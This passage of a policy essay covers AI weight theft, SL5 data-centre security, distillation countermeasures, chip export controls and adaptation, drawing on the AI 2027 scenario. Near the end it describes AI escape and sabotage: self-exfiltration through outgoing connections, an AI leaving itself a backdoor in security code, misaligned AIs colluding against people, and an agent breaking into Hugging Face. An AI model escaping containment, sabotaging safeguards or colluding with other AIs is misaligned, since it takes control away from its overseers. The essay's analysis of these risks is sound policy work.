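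Published research could help a secret project too. The plan is meant to limit this by slowing algorithmic progress and relying more on additional chips, which are harder to hide. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one critic considered this insufficient because he feared that researchers would find and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict such knowledge to people with security clearances and have Chinese and American researchers work in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the method and could use it in secret. One author was open to stricter limits but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

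The disagreement is partly about who is most likely to misuse a powerful method. Publishing the method gives it to everyone, including people outside any treaty, while shared secrecy keeps it within two governments unless a third steals it. That risk of theft brings back much of the espionage problem that openness was supposed to remove.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness about how companies train their models but objects that the plan lacks procedures for settling disputes about what to do next, though it describes in detail how governments would monitor compute. This gap is serious because the plan depends on two rivals repeatedly agreeing to raise a limit.

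The politics may be harder still. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan wins China over by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Yet Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Alexander's account supports part of this objection. He says that a lot of work went into making China's consent believable, on the grounds that an enforced tie would suit a country that is losing, but that the plan simply assumed America would make wise decisions.

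*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-executed ten-year version of the plan, 50% with a crude slowdown of the same length and 20% with no slowdown. These are rough personal guesses by one of the plan's authors, and the 95% assumes that the two countries reach an agreement and carry it out well.

A theft before the negotiations could change what each side would give up or gain by agreeing to a tie. If China already had the best American model and the methods behind it, Washington would concede less by sharing them, but China would also gain less from a tie it had nearly achieved. In *AI 2027*, China still wants a treaty after the theft because it is short of compute, and the Americans refuse because they are still ahead.

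## Security measures meant to stop weight theft

If stealing one file can bring a rival almost level, a developer needs security that can withstand a state before it trains a model that the state will want. Security added after a theft protects only later models. In *AI 2027*, the President's new security requirements come too late to prevent the theft of Agent-2. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that because the infrastructure for protecting weights takes years to build, a country that expected human-level AI in three or four years had to begin a crash programme in 2024. Otherwise, it would have to either press ahead and let China copy the result, or wait for the security and risk losing its lead.

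He asked American companies for enough security to stay ahead of China's actual efforts, rather than maximum security at once. They could begin with the habits of secretive trading firms and add stricter measures with the government's help as the threat grew. The plan's weakness is that a state can make stealing an AI model its top priority within a day, while a new kind of data centre takes years to build. Attackers need time to prepare too, though, as Russia finds when it tries to steal Agent-2.

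Protecting the weights also cannot preserve a longer lead than the other routes of proliferation allow, which is currently three to eight months. Protection would be much more valuable if that lead began to grow.

### What each measure is for

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access to the weights. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at a company like OpenAI could work with them at the end of 2024. At his rate of one spy per 200 insiders, a group this large almost certainly includes a spy. With 100 people the chance is still 39%, so a smaller team is not enough. A company can also require two people to approve every important operation on the weights. The chance that 100 people include at least two spies is only 9%, and those two would have to approve the same operation. These figures assume a foreign service recruits each spy independently, which may be optimistic, since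 one spy can help find the next.

Limits on outgoing data rely on model weights being too large to copy out quickly, so they do not protect algorithmic secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise several terabytes or pass them on in conversation. In *AI 2027*, the data centre from which Agent-2 is stolen can send out about 100 gigabytes a second, fast enough to copy out the 10 terabytes of Agent-3 in under two minutes. OpenBrain's later limits would stretch the theft over three months, which means letting out no more than about 1.3 megabytes a second. That is still enough for some 300,000 tokens of text each second, so researchers can read their results and a moderate number of users can get answers.

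Isolated networks put more barriers between an intruder and the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of requirements for SL5. In its design, the network for training and internal use has no connection to the outside world. Separate zones within that network hold the weights and run only code that staff have tested and signed. AI models run their research experiments elsewhere in the network, so an intruder who took over a researcher's computer would still not have reached the weights. Each zone must fit in one facility, and anything too large for its narrow outgoing connection must be moved on encrypted storage devices.

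Hardware encryption is meant to protect the weights when an attacker already controls the server. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, so the attacker cannot read them from the rest of the machine or the cables between machines. According to Thiergart and colleagues, chips on sale do not yet provide enough of this protection, partly because their makers do not account for physical attacks. Aschenbrenner warned against relying on encryption alone because attackers regularly find ways around it. In *AI 2027*, the thieves get around it with an insider's access. Guards, controlled entrances and shielded rooms are meant to stop people from reaching the machines or picking up the signals they emit.

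Vetting and compartments are meant to reduce the risk from employees. The draft standard sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those closest to the weights. Compartments limit what any one employee can give away. They are a core principle in RAND's report on algorithmic secrets, because limits on data can't stop an employee from taking an idea out.

Private companies can do only part of this. A government can investigate applicants in depth, threaten leakers with prison and test a company's defences with its own hackers. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought China, if it made the theft its first priority, could probably still take the weights despite an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10%. Thiergart and colleagues describe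 their five tiers as the best private substitute for government clearances, but leave open whether any private vetting would be good enough.

### How long it would take

Dean asked about SL5 in the same workshop poll as his question on theft. Of the 27 respondents, 17 agreed that no AI company would "voluntarily and successfully" reach SL5 for its weights without pressure or strong incentives from the law and help from the government. Five disagreed. The statement combines willingness with ability, so it is unclear which of the two the 17 doubted.

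Another statement was that a whole development effort could reach SL5 in under six months if the government made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion. Fifteen respondents disagreed, six agreed and six were neutral. As with the question on theft, the sample was self-selected.

In *AI 2027*, the step from SL3 to SL5 takes about twelve months. Dean bases this partly on his second poll, whose ten participants gave a 33% chance that the government would respond to the theft of an excellent hacking AI by raising security to SL5 within six months. The poll is only loose support for the estimate, because a low answer could mean either that the work is slow or that the government would not try. The participants also gave a 41.5% chance that a data centre the size of Stargate, OpenAI's building project, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this figure for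 the scenario because the government in it is more involved and the AI more capable.

Twelve months may still be too short. That estimate assumes a top-priority government effort aided by AI that outperforms human security experts. Such AI could find software flaws quickly, but it would help less with pouring concrete or getting a new generation of chips into production. Thiergart and colleagues write that security features in AI chips take years to develop, and that a company has to influence the chip makers' plans while the design is still open.

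They propose doing the slow work early, so that American companies can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch to it within six months of deciding to. The six months start only once the buildings, hardware and staff are ready, so this does not contradict the 15 doubters in Dean's poll.

2028 would be too late even if the scenario's calendar were adjusted to the slower pace of real progress. A model like Agent-2 would then appear in about August 2027, so a company that needed twelve months for the final upgrade would have had to be at SL3 and start work on it by August 2026.

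Data centres that only run models may be easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that could keep a model safe from advanced state attackers and that builders could start on now with "proven technologies", such as strict separation of systems and one-way data connections. RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response, where a government might accept a slower and more expensive service. Training sites would still need their own protection. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the computers used to run models need protection too, because companies will need even more of them than they need for training, and a thief can take the weights from either.

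### What the companies promise

Anthropic used to promise more security than it does now. Its earlier policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the security standard called ASL-3 as protection against weight theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic later split its threshold for AI research in two. The higher threshold, for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress, would have required protection against states as well.

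Anthropic had also committed to pausing if it could not provide the required safeguards in time, but it dropped this commitment in the third version of the policy, in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the company's announcement, adds a practical reason, citing RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community.

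Anthropic's remaining commitment is ASL-3 for all its models, now with protection against insiders. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company also recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including chief executives, and aim for RAND's SL4. SL4 is one level below what it would take to stop the operation in *AI 2027*, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it.

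Cotra concludes that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration since the policy changed. If she is right, the old policy would by now have required the company to protect its weights against theft by states or to pause.

The frameworks that other leading developers published in 2025 were no more ambitious. Google DeepMind recommended levels up to SL4 for AI that could automate AI research, and also noted that one company's precautions achieve little unless others take them too. OpenAI, which did not use RAND's scale, promised to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had worked out suitable safeguards.

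If two American developers are only a month apart, as in Veld's story, a thief can take the model from whichever is easier to rob, so SL5 at the leader would protect little more than a month's lead. One company's policy cannot fix this, which is a good argument for a common requirement. It is a weaker argument for waiting until everyone agrees, because a company that improves its security still keeps out criminals who could not rob its better-protected competitors.

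### Work on a common standard

The effort to define SL5 has grown quickly. Thiergart said in May 2025 that her task force had around 40 people, and its technical section alone had about 100 by March 2026. The draft standard's acknowledgements include Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, with a note that the people named do not necessarily endorse all of it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by IST, the institute that hosts the project, lists data centre operators and chip providers among the participants. The group is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

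NIST, the government's standards institute, held a two-day workshop in July 2026 where Thiergart presented the SL5 requirements (NIST, 2026). Other speakers in the same session presented a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for data centre security. The work on an SL3 standard reflects how far most of the industry is from having SL5 as its next step.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST guide published in the same month, compares the threats to AI data centres with existing protections. It responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the guide's recommendations as basic.

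Ordinary security rules leave gaps at AI data centres. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think-tank study, notes that common methods of monitoring company networks may not cope with the amount of data moving through these sites. Operators may also hesitate to shut down machines during a suspected break-in, because every lost hour of computing is expensive. FAI recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven set of rules until a full standard exists. Thiergart and colleagues took the same approach, building their draft on NIST's general security catalogue.

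Because a standard does not ensure that anyone adopts it, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. His 2024 report for RAND had already called for immediate investment, well beyond what companies were likely to make on their own.

### What the law requires

American law mostly leaves the protection of weights to the companies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued on 30 November that Washington should treat that protection as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. According to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies were not keeping up with China's efforts to steal technology.

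The main federal action is an executive order of 2 June 2026, which Mills describes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). Under it, the National Security Agency and other bodies assess how well leading models can hack, and company cooperation is voluntary. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to the weights of two Anthropic models for the first time, but the aim was to restrict access to their hacking abilities, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks.

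Congress has considered stricter rules. The American AI Security Act, a bill from September 2026, would give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release. The agency would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, not whether someone could steal it. A 2025 bill addressed theft more directly. It would have the agency write a security "playbook" for highly sensitive AI systems, including plans for emergencies, according to *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025).

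The government can also use its own purchases to improve security. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The President in *AI 2027* also uses government contracts in this way. Contracts are quicker to change than laws, but they give the government little influence over a developer that doesn't need its business.

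State laws rely on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's law would have dealt poorly with the theft in *AI 2027*. It requires developers to report weight theft as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, and a state that quietly copies a model for research would cause neither. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which, according to Kaplan, excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

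### The price of a slower leader

Strict security slows research. Thiergart said in 2025 that the compartments common in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that official clearances took too long for the industry. Many of the technical staff are not American citizens, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft standard might also prevent companies from training one model across several distant sites, because they would have to carry the weights between sites on storage devices. The draft lists this as an open question on which ideas are welcome.

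Aschenbrenner replied that the United States would be better off moving at 90% speed and keeping its secrets than moving at full speed while a rival copies everything. He conceded that a 10% slowdown could hurt a single company competing with others, which is also Anthropic's argument for dropping its unilateral commitments. But he thought slowing all of them equally was in the national interest. He also expected the government to demand drastic measures eventually, and thought they would be far more disruptive if companies had to introduce them all at once.

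His comparison assumes that theft is nearly certain without the measures and unlikely with them, but a smaller reduction in risk could also justify the slowdown. By the earlier estimate from Dean's figures, the theft of Agent-2 shortens OpenBrain's lead by 5.8 months. A leader that works 10% slower for a year loses about 1.2 months. By this rough calculation, the measures are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of such a theft by at least 21 percentage points, for example from 60% to 39%.

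| Slowdown of the leader's research | For 6 months | For 1 year | For 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 10 points | 21 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 21 points | 41 points |
| 25% | 26 points | 52 points | Never worthwhile |
| 50% | 52 points | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

Aschenbrenner's 10% therefore seems worthwhile for about a year, if the measures work. Measures that halve the speed of research would be worthwhile only briefly, just before the arrival of a model that a state would do almost anything to get. The table includes only the months of lead. It leaves out the harm that terrorists could do with stolen weights, which would be a reason for more security, and it assumes a single theft that helps the thief as much as the one in *AI 2027*. If the stolen model didn't help with research, the theft would reduce the leader's advantage by less, and the same measures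 would be harder to justify.

The burden of security also changes over time. When AI does most of the research inside an isolated network, far fewer people need access, so strict rules for staff are least burdensome at about the time when the weights are most valuable. This supports the plan to build the facilities early and switch to the strictest rules later.

### The price of secrecy

*AI 2027* also depicts security measures doing harm other than slowing research. OpenBrain's clearance process removes possible whistleblowers five months before a whistleblower gives the public its first warning about Agent-4. A more thorough purge would not have made the weights any safer, and it might have prevented that warning from reaching the public.

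America's allies know very little. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the British AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as public release, so Britain does not hear about Agent-2 or Agent-3. Allies in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership get useful information and limited access to Agent-3 only in August, when the United States wants their goodwill for a possible conflict. The secrecy hides more from friendly governments than from China, whose spies have known about Agent-2 since January.

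Much of this has little to do with protecting the weights. OpenBrain could have told British evaluators what Agent-2 could do, or let them test it inside the data centre, without giving anyone a copy. A description of the model's abilities might make a foreign government more interested in stealing it, but China does not need the description to want the model. The case for keeping methods from outsiders is stronger, since an explanation of a method may be all a rival needs to use it.

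Arnold, a political scientist, has written about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, but he favours strict secrecy for the most dangerous models. He compares their developers to private nuclear facilities and thinks that requiring only transparency would leave them open to spies. He would sort models into three tiers by risk. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. Developers of medium-risk models would have to disclose information and evaluate the models' safety, while the state enforced secrecy for weights and new methods. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances and a new kind of classification that covers the models and how to build them.

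The intermediate tier is the most useful part of the proposal because it separates what the public should know from what a thief could use. The top tier has much less of that separation. Arnold would have a task force of company executives, independent scientists and security officials set the boundaries between tiers, including when a model is dangerous enough to be kept secret from the public.

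Secrecy can also concentrate power. In Dean's forecast, only about 100 OpenBrain employees have broad access to recent secrets by December 2027, and a committee of ten decides whether to keep using Agent-4. A group that small can protect information well, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is making mistakes or using the AI for its own ends.

Secrecy has begun to extend to the rules themselves. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with the companies, and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that in October the government's framework for AI models was still unpublished, and that it was unclear even who was allowed to read it. There may be good reasons to hide the tests for a model's hacking skills,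 but it is much harder to see how a foreign spy would benefit from knowing which models the framework covers.

### Measures worth having without a theft

Several of the measures would also help to contain an AI that tried to escape. A narrow outgoing connection, for example, makes it harder for an AI to copy itself to an outside server. Dean's figures for AI hacking would give DeepCent's December 2027 model a 50% chance of escaping, but he uses his own judgement to lower this to 10% because DeepCent has reached SL5 for its weights. He also warns that an AI that writes much of the security code could leave itself a way out, which is roughly what Agent-4 does in Veld's story. Thiergart does not expect any data centre to contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but she thinks strong containment could allow time to find better solutions.

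Allowing only tested and approved code to run near the weights and requiring two people to agree to important changes also protect against sabotage, and would catch some honest mistakes. Thiergart considers protection against sabotage the main reason for strong security if China catches up. A rival with an equally good model has less reason to steal one but more reason to damage its competitor's.

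Access controls could reduce the danger of concentrated power if they applied to everyone. An executive who could change a model alone might secretly train it to favour him. Anthropic's recommendation to guard against insiders up to the chief executive is therefore among the most valuable in its policy. However, a company's security staff may struggle to enforce such controls against the person who employs them.

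The case for other measures depends much more on the threat of espionage. Compartmentalizing research slows it down and is hard to justify unless someone is trying to steal it. Excluding foreign staff deprives a company of talent, and the last spy in *AI 2027* is not a Chinese national anyway. Dismissing people for their views on AI safety would be a mistake even during a spying campaign, because they are among the employees most likely to notice when a model misbehaves.

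## Policies for the routes other than theft

Even perfect weight security would have changed little about how Chinese developers kept up with American ones between 2024 and 2026. As far as the public record shows, they did their own research, bought answers through intermediaries and rented chips abroad, none of which SL5 data centres would stop. A government that planned only for the theft in *AI 2027* would also overlook the models that Chinese companies give away, which are now the best open models available.

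Each of these routes has its own countermeasures, but nearly all of them only delay the spread of a capability, often by less than a year.

### Making distillation harder

Checking who signs up for an account achieves little by itself, because the Chinese buyers come through resellers. A useful check would have to cover the resellers' customers, but the grey-market services have no reason to cooperate.

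The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI recommends monitoring account behavior for signs of distillation. Warning signs include subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and volumes that only a large company would normally need. The advisory also recommends that developers, cloud providers and resellers compare what they see, because distillation campaigns spread their requests over many of them. When a company suspects distillation, the agencies recommend subtly altering its model's answers to make them less useful as training data.

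When distillers are rare, altering the answers sent to suspected distillers risks giving honest customers worse answers. In an invented example, one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detection system catches 95% of distillers but also flags 1% of honest customers. It would flag more than ten honest customers for every distiller it caught. Those customers could complain if they lost access, but they might never find out that their answers were slightly worse. Toner also expects that many measures against distillation would create obstacles for legitimate users.

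Companies can also hide a model's reasoning and show customers only a summary. This should make the answers less useful to a distiller, at least on the easier problems, where worked solutions helped most in *The Distillation Game*. But hiding o1's reasoning did not stop DeepSeek from matching the model within months, and hidden reasoning can also leak. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reported in October that the security company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction" process that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

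The best evidence that the countermeasures work is Z.AI's delay in releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release it in November but had not done so by the 26th. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous account of one model, but it supports the American agencies' view that Z.AI relies on answers from American models. Moonshot seems to have had less trouble, since it released Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month, only about two months behind the American leaders.

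Safeguards on closed models also protect only the abilities that no open model has yet. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and train another model on its answers, or on its full next-word probabilities, without an account. By Raschka's measure, blocking distillers therefore protects a lead of about three months, and American companies have to start again with every new model.

Toner warned the Senate that a policy aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example if companies neglected Chinese cyberattacks to focus on distillation. She prefers measures that also help against other threats. AI companies already share some information about attacks under a 2015 law, but she had heard privately that their lawyers advise them to limit this for fear of antitrust cases. She wants the Justice Department to clarify what the companies may do together. Such guidance would cost very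 little and help against hackers and spies too.

### Limiting chips and rented computing

Independent replication takes a lot of compute, so chip controls are the main way to slow it. They also affect the other routes, because distillers need chips to train their models and thieves need chips to run stolen models.

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip export policy in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). At the end of May, BIS (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that they need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. According to Quartz (2026), the concern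 was that Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, after Washington announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader rule.

Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others, which a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote use into line with the existing limits on shipping chips.

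The rule could slow Moonshot considerably. The Business Times, again citing unnamed sources, reports that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the American leaders when it came out. If every new flagship model came out that far behind, lengthening the gap between releases from six months to a year would increase Moonshot's lag just before each new release from nine months to 15. Its average lag would rise from six months to nine.

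The effect on China as a whole would probably be smaller, since another Chinese company may release a better model in the meantime. Moonshot also improves its models between major releases, as it did with K3.1 Pro. The forecast assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, and The Business Times published the forecast when the rule had been in force for only a week. One source expected the rule to delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

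The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes simultaneous pressure from Washington and American AI companies. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from a lack of chips and how much from a lack of American models' answers to train on. The two issues already overlapped in the dispute over Kimi K3, in which Moonshot was accused of both distilling American models and using export-controlled Nvidia chips (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*).

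Chip controls delay followers longer when the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls more slowly. If controls make compute k times as expensive for a follower, and the cost of reaching that level falls by a factor of r each year, the follower reaches it ln(k)/ln(r) years later than it would without the controls. The table takes r from three estimates described earlier: the fourfold fall in training costs that Ord cites, the sixfold gain in efficiency from Ho and colleagues, and the lower figure from the forum post on catching up.

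| Cost of compute for the follower | Delay if costs fall fourfold a year | Delay if they fall sixfold | Delay if they fall 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3 times as high | 10 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10 times as high | 20 months | 15 months | 10 months |

Aschenbrenner guessed that chip controls made compute about three times as expensive in China, which would delay its developers by five to ten months. That is close to their actual lag, so the controls may explain much of it. The delay stays the same for each new capability as long as the controls hold. It would shrink if China learned to make good chips cheaply, or if its developers found compute-saving methods faster than American developers did.

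Z.AI is trying to save compute. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the release partly makes up for Z.AI's missing flagship.

Chinese companies are also looking for chips in new places. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for running its models but also asked about training. The new requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so renting in Europe would not by itself avoid it. Enforcement would still be difficult because a data centre has to find out who is behind an order, as an AI company does with a suspicious account. Data centres in Asia are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, according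 to The Business Times.

Blocking distillation and controlling chips could both make theft more attractive, because a company that can no longer buy another model's answers to train on, or rent enough chips, has more to gain from stealing a finished model. Chip controls also limit how many copies of a stolen model the company could run and how many experiments it could do with them. Blocking distillation limits neither, so a government that does it should expect more attempts at theft.

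### Deciding which weights to publish

A developer can prevent the open release of its own model by keeping the weights private, unless somebody steals them, but it cannot stop another company from publishing an equally good model. If the US government banned American companies from publishing weights, the most capable open models would remain available, because Chinese companies publish them. American restrictions would matter more if an American company were about to publish a model that no Chinese company could match.

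Washington has mostly debated whether Americans should be allowed to use Chinese models. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) links the debate to the growing use of these models outside China. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese models in the United States. According to The Record, the chairs found that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are good, cheap and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

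Keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems is reasonable, since a model can contain hidden behaviour. This reduces dependence on those models but does nothing to stop capability from spreading. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that nobody outside the United States would lose access. It argues that a general ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage and damage talks with Beijing on AI safety. It also notes that Hugging Face used Z.AI's open model GLM 5.2 in July to defend itself against an OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems. Better American open models would also reduce the dependence, but they would add another source of capable weights that anyone can download.

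Delaying the publication of weights would do more against misuse than banning Chinese models from American offices. Moonshot planned to wait eleven days before publishing Kimi K3's weights, which might be enough time to test a model for dangerous abilities but hardly enough to repair the systems it could attack. A delay of several months would give defenders a useful head start. The US government cannot impose a delay on Chinese developers, so it would need the Chinese government's cooperation or a voluntary decision by the companies.

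### Adaptation as an alternative to containment

All of these measures are meant to control who has a capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that such control becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that it obstructs beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. The paper recommends adaptation as well, which means reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

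Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), explains why containment weakens over time. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once someone has reached a particular level of ability, the cost of matching it falls rapidly. Governments can therefore keep track of the few developers that can afford the most advanced models, but they have a much harder time keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it.

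Toner was answering Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting weights and building safeguards into models. She compared their plan to controlling uranium in a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less of it. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

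Nuclear controls required an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were somewhat enforceable only because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI chips are the closest equivalent, but the number needed for a given ability keeps falling. Toner wrote that within a couple of years, a high-end gaming chip can often do what once required a world-class computing cluster. Epoch AI later found that this takes less than a year, which suggests that her estimate was cautious.

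Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which society can prepare. Governments could help operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, and developers could build the latest AI into defensive software before attackers have anything as good. Against engineered diseases, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as examples from a non-specialist.

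Epoch AI's comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models suggests that the buffer for hacking is now about six or seven months. That is enough time to fix many software flaws, but far too little to develop a vaccine or replace the control systems of a power grid. Defenders can also waste the time they have. Epoch AI's test on Firefox shows that faster delivery of Mozilla's fixes would have protected users whichever model an attacker had.

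Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer in two ways. They can delay wide availability a little, and Toner supports limited measures of this kind, including the usual gap between closed and open models. They can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier and start preparing before the first model has them. Forecasting seems especially valuable for slow projects such as vaccines, because these take years and no plausible export control would delay availability that long.

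Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a broader case for adaptation in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the scenario gives its leading AI almost godlike powers by 2030 while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. In the race ending, the AI kills most people with biological weapons. Buterin expects that a world that had already cured cancer would also have far better air filters, constant testing for new viruses and quick ways to strengthen people's immune systems.

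Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest immune boost by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18. He puts the total at 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles, but that is true only near the top of his range. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so after a tenfold reduction each case would still cause more than one new case. His argument does not depend on complete success, though, because even a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI from trying it.

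Buterin makes a similar argument about software. An AI that finds security flaws is most dangerous if only the attacker has it. If everyone has one, developers can find the flaws before they release their programs. He concludes that defence is hopeless mainly in worlds where one developer gets far ahead of the rest. Spreading capability would then be a safety measure, and both hostility to open models and the urge to beat China would add to the danger. He still wants to slow development of the most advanced AI, preferably through a treaty on the best chips, and says that openness alone does not make speeding up the frontier good.

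### When a few months could decide the outcome

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that hostility to open models becomes riskier if Buterin is right about defence, and that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward. But he thought that a defender six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose, because the more advanced AI could find a strategy the defender had missed or sabotage the countermeasures. *AI 2027* assumes that progress in August 2027 runs at 25 times the normal pace. At that rate, six months would contain more than 12 years of ordinary progress.

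The same arithmetic makes containment more valuable at the frontier. A delay of months that hardly matters for a chatbot could decide who controls the first AI that outperforms human researchers. It could also give the leader time for safety work, if the leader used it that way. Weight theft would eliminate the delay when it was most valuable, and distillation could shorten it if the leader sold access to the model.

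Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month delay seemed fine, because both an AI takeover and the physical defences against it would take years to build. This is a good answer for attacks that need factories or robots, but it is much less reassuring about hacking, where an attacker may need only a better model. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, raised the possibility that if several superintelligent AIs existed and all of them were misaligned, they might cooperate against people instead of keeping each other in check.

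Adaptation also requires somebody to build the defences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, asked in the same discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Such a tool was feasible and the harm was visible, but the harm came before the tool. Kokotajlo added that in *AI 2027* the defences would have to come from the same AI systems that people need protection from. Those systems could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop them.

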